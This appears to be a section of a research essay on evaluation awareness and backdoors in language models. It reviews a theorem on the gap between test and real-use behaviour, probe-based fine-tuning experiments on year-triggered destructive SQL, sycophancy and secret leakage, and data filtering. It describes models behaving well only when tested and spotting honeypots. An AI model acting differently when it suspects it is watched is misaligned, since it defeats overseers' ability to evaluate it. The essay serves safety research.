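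A developer only needs to ensure that the model responds the same way to the same request, whether or not it sees signs of a test, and can leave information about those signs in the model. Cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. Under these principles, Claude may say that it might be in a test, but should behave as if the consequences could be real. The total amount of information in a representation does not measure this consistency.

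No known study applies a compression penalty to evaluation awareness in a frontier model. The arguments above suggest that such a penalty would fail, but they are predictions.

### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a simpler version of the same problem. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes the standard attack on an image classifier. An attacker adds a pattern, such as a small patch, to a few training images and relabels them as a class the attacker chooses. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns any image with the pattern to that class. A model that misbehaves only in real use would work in much the same way, with signs of real use as the trigger.

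There is no well-known test of whether a compression penalty removes planted triggers, but the definitions in the first section give a clear prediction. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and an attacker adds the trigger to 1% of the images in nine of them and relabels those images as the tenth. Once the network has recognised the original class, recording whether the trigger is present takes another 0.073 bits on average. It also adds 0.073 bits of information about the label, because labels are changed exactly when the trigger is present.

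The trigger provides one bit of information about the label per bit stored, which is the best possible ratio, so an ideal bottleneck keeps it at every β below one. VIB's approximation doesn't discourage keeping the trigger either, because an image with the trigger can have the same codes as ordinary images of the attacker's class.

A preference for easily learned features would not remove the trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that networks learn poisoned examples faster than ordinary ones. Its defence picks out examples whose loss is already low early in training, then trains the network to unlearn the connection between the trigger and the label. This doesn't require knowing which examples the attacker changed, but it depends on the trigger being unusually easy to learn, which may not hold for a judgement that combines many weak signs of a test.

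### How much information a change in behaviour needs

The most direct attempt to hide the setting from a language model uses a targeted penalty. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, begins with a theorem about how differently a model can behave in tests and real use. Here Z is everything the model observes, A is the action it takes, and the loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to B. The gap is the difference between the average loss in tests and in real use. With both settings equally likely, the theorem states that

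gap ≤ B·√(2·I(Z;R)),

where the information is in nats. The proof goes as follows.

1. The model chooses A from Z alone, so by the data processing inequality I(A;R) ≤ I(Z;R).
2. Let P be the distribution of actions in tests, Q the distribution in real use, and M their average. Then I(A;R) = ½·KL[P‖M] + ½·KL[Q‖M].
3. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2). Applying it to P and M, and then to Q and M, and adding the two distances gives TV(P,Q) ≤ √(2·I(A;R)).
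4. For a loss between 0 and B, moving from P to Q changes the average by at most B·TV(P,Q). Combining this with the earlier steps gives the bound.

The paper's appendix derives twice this value, then drops the factor of two as a matter of convention. The smaller constant is correct because the loss is never negative, not by convention.

The gap can never exceed B, so the theorem adds no further limit once I(Z;R) reaches 0.5 nats (0.72 bits). Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5% of B requires I(Z;R) to be at most 0.00125 nats (0.0018 bits). At that level, nobody could identify the setting from Z with more than 52.5% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing. An auditor would need about 1,600 independent examples to distinguish those two accuracies at two standard errors.

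Even a gap of 5% of B may be far too large. Because B is the worst possible loss, a gap of that size allows the worst outcome to occur in one real interaction in twenty without ever occurring in a test. Limiting the gap to g·B requires I(Z;R) ≤ g²/2. To limit the worst outcome to one in a million interactions, I(Z;R) must be at most 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats, which no probe could verify.

Differences in the requests between settings also count against the model. In the refusal example, the answers of a model that always responds correctly contain 0.193 nats of information about the setting, even though the model follows the same policy throughout. That is about 150 times the amount that would guarantee a gap of at most 5%.

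The proof also requires the loss function to be the same in both settings. Step 4 compares the averages of a single function under two distributions, but Santos-Grueiro defines the gap with a loss that may depend on the setting and states that the proof does not assume the two losses are equal. Without that assumption, the theorem is false. Suppose a model always sends a certain email. In a test the email is not delivered and the loss is zero, but in real use it reaches its victim and the loss is B. The action contains no information about the setting, so the bound is zero, but the gap is B. This case is realistic because sandboxes are designed to prevent harmful actions from having real effects.

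A model can have a small gap and still behave badly. If it is equally harmful in both settings, it has no gap, though ordinary tests would then be more likely to expose it.

### Training against a probe

No training method can reduce the information in the text that a model receives, so Santos-Grueiro tries to make the setting hard to read from the model's internal state. The method, Regime-Blind Fine-Tuning, attaches a probe to the residual stream after the last layer. The probe is a small network with a hidden layer of 512 neurons, and it learns to predict the setting from the vector at the last token. The language model learns to minimise

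task loss − λ·(probe loss),

which rewards it for making the probe fail, as in adversarial training for fairness. Santos-Grueiro rejects the indiscriminate removal of context as neither feasible nor desirable.

A gradient reversal layer lets both networks train at once. It passes the model's vector to the probe unchanged, but multiplies the training signal by a negative number on its way back to the language model. The signal then changes the language model in ways that make the probe worse, and the size of the multiplier sets the strength of the penalty.

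The information can survive this design. For example, the fairness work showed that an encoder can keep the probe it trains against from recovering information that a new probe can still recover. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this and describes the method as making it harder for a model to act on the setting, not as erasing the information.

Hiding the setting at the last layer constrains the next token. But when the model writes later tokens, it can still use the earlier layers' representations of the prompt, which the penalty does not directly restrict. A model could therefore begin two answers identically and finish them differently.

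### Three tasks and two models

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters, on three artificial tasks. In each task, a cue stands in for a real sign that the model is being tested.

- In the sycophancy task, the prompt describes the user as a scientist or a flat-earther and asks about the shape of the Earth. The training answer is a sphere for the scientist and flat for the flat-earther.
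- In the planted-trigger task, the prompt gives the year as 2025 or 2026 and asks for a database command. For 2025 the training answer is harmless, and for 2026 it also deletes a table.
- In the data-leakage task, some prompts begin with a debug tag. The model is supposed to have memorised a secret string that it reveals when it sees the tag. The training answers are harmless with and without the tag.

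In the main runs, Santos-Grueiro raised the penalty gradually from zero and recorded the probe's accuracy and whether the model still gave the bad answer. The table gives the penalty's strength as the multiplier on the reversed gradient.

| Task | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The probe fell to chance near 0.5, but the bad answer continued until about 1.0 | The bad answer stopped near 0.375 with the probe still above chance, then returned |
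| Planted trigger | No effect up to 1.0; the probe stayed at its maximum | The bad answer stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned |
| Data leakage | The leak stopped and the probe fell to chance near 0.83 | The leak stopped between about 0.44 and 0.63, returned, then stopped again |

The data-leakage result in Qwen is the only clear success. The model stopped revealing the secret just as the probe stopped working, and it kept completing its ordinary task. A version trained the same way but without the penalty still leaked the secret.

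The planted trigger had the opposite result in Qwen. The model kept producing the destructive command at every strength, and the probe could always decode the year. The method failed even though the developer knew the exact trigger and had labelled every example of it. This counts against Santos-Grueiro's suggestion that the method could neutralise triggers unknown to developers if they work by signalling real use.

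The training answers probably explain much of the contrast. In the data-leakage task, they do not depend on the tag, so the tag is a nuisance in the strict sense and the model can ignore it without losing accuracy. In the trigger task, the answer depends entirely on the year. A model that gives both training answers correctly has to keep a full bit about the year, so the penalty conflicts with the task loss. A developer trying to remove a backdoor would normally train on good answers, so the trigger task may be harder than the practical problem. But the training answers cannot be the whole explanation, because the sycophancy answers also depend on the cue and Qwen eventually dropped it.

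In Llama, the bad behaviour returned in all three tasks. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the penalty first suppresses the simplest encoding of the cue and that the model then finds another. If so, a developer who stopped training while the behaviour was suppressed would see a success that further training might undo. For sycophancy in Qwen, the probe failed well before the behaviour changed, so a developer who relied on the probe alone would have declared the problem solved too early.

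### One prompt, eighty steps

The experiments are too small to show how well the method works. Each run lasted 80 training steps. The sycophancy data was two sentences, repeated 60 times each, and the test was a single fixed prompt. The model always chose its most likely next token, so repeating the prompt gave the same answer and the score could only be 0% or 100%. A tiny shift in probability would therefore be enough to produce the sudden drops in the score that Santos-Grueiro describes as "stability cliffs".

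It is hard to tell why the bad answer returned in Llama, because the penalty grew with every step and a stronger penalty therefore also meant more training. If the ramp ended at 1.0, a strength of 0.83 came at about step 66 of 80. The extra training, rather than the stronger penalty, may have brought the bad answer back. Santos-Grueiro planned for this by restarting training at fixed strengths, but the tables of outcomes cover only the runs with a rising penalty.

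Simple word searches decided whether an answer was good or bad. In the sycophancy task, any answer containing "plane" counts as agreement with the flat-earther, so "The Earth is a planet" would count. In the data-leakage task, any output without the secret counts as useful, even nonsense. The published training examples for that task never contain the secret, so it is unclear how the model memorised it.

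The paper is also inconsistent. For the trigger in Llama, the probe is near chance according to a caption, but never gets there according to the text and the table of outcomes. For sycophancy in Qwen, Santos-Grueiro chose a fixed strength of 0.06 as the middle of the transition, but the chart's caption places the changes at about 0.5 and 1.0. The fixed strength for the trigger in Qwen, 0.75, is also described as the middle of a transition, but the chart does not show one.

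The cues are also much simpler than real signs of testing, since a year or a debug tag is a single explicit phrase that always appears in the same place. To apply the method to evaluation awareness, a developer would need labelled examples of tests and real use that cover the cues a model might rely on later. Some of those cues do not exist yet, because real use always includes events from after training, and no penalty can train on those in advance. When Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, whether news articles could have been part of its training data, it classified all of them correctly. With explicit dates removed, it still used hints in the text to identify articles that were too recent.

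### Withholding documents about AI training

The main alternative is to keep a model from learning what a test looks like. Developers would filter the pre-training data to remove documents about how they train, test and monitor AI systems. A crude filter could drop whole websites and research archives, while a more careful one could use a language model to remove only the passages that describe evaluations or methods for detecting deception.

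Filtering documents about AI testing out of the training data is meant to reduce what a model can infer about its setting, even though the input contains the same clues. A model that has never read about honeypots may not recognize an unlocked safe in a test scenario as bait. These documents are a tiny share of all training text, so removing the most sensitive ones would probably do little harm to general ability. A broad filter that also removed most research on machine learning could reduce it much more.

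The proposal has limits. Developers want models to help with safety research, which requires the withheld knowledge. They could teach it later to a separate model that has passed its tests, but that model would then know what to look for in the next round. A capable model might infer the missing information from what remains, or find it online if it has web access. Training can also teach a model what artificial tasks look like. A model that practises on thousands of simulated offices with the same kinds of invented names may recognise the next one without having read about evaluations.

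Testers can also make the tests harder to recognize. Santos-Grueiro compares the problem to malware that detects when it is running in an analyst's sandbox and stays harmless until it gets out. Security teams respond partly by removing signs of the sandbox. Some researchers have begun to do the same for language models, using a probe to find prompts that look like tests and rewriting them to resemble real use. Santos-Grueiro reports that this changes how models behave, which suggests that the original tests were misleading. Unlike a penalty on the model's internal state, rewriting reduces the information in the input and leaves the model able to use context when a task requires it. Rewriting becomes harder as models detect subtler cues, and a probe can help only with cues it can detect.
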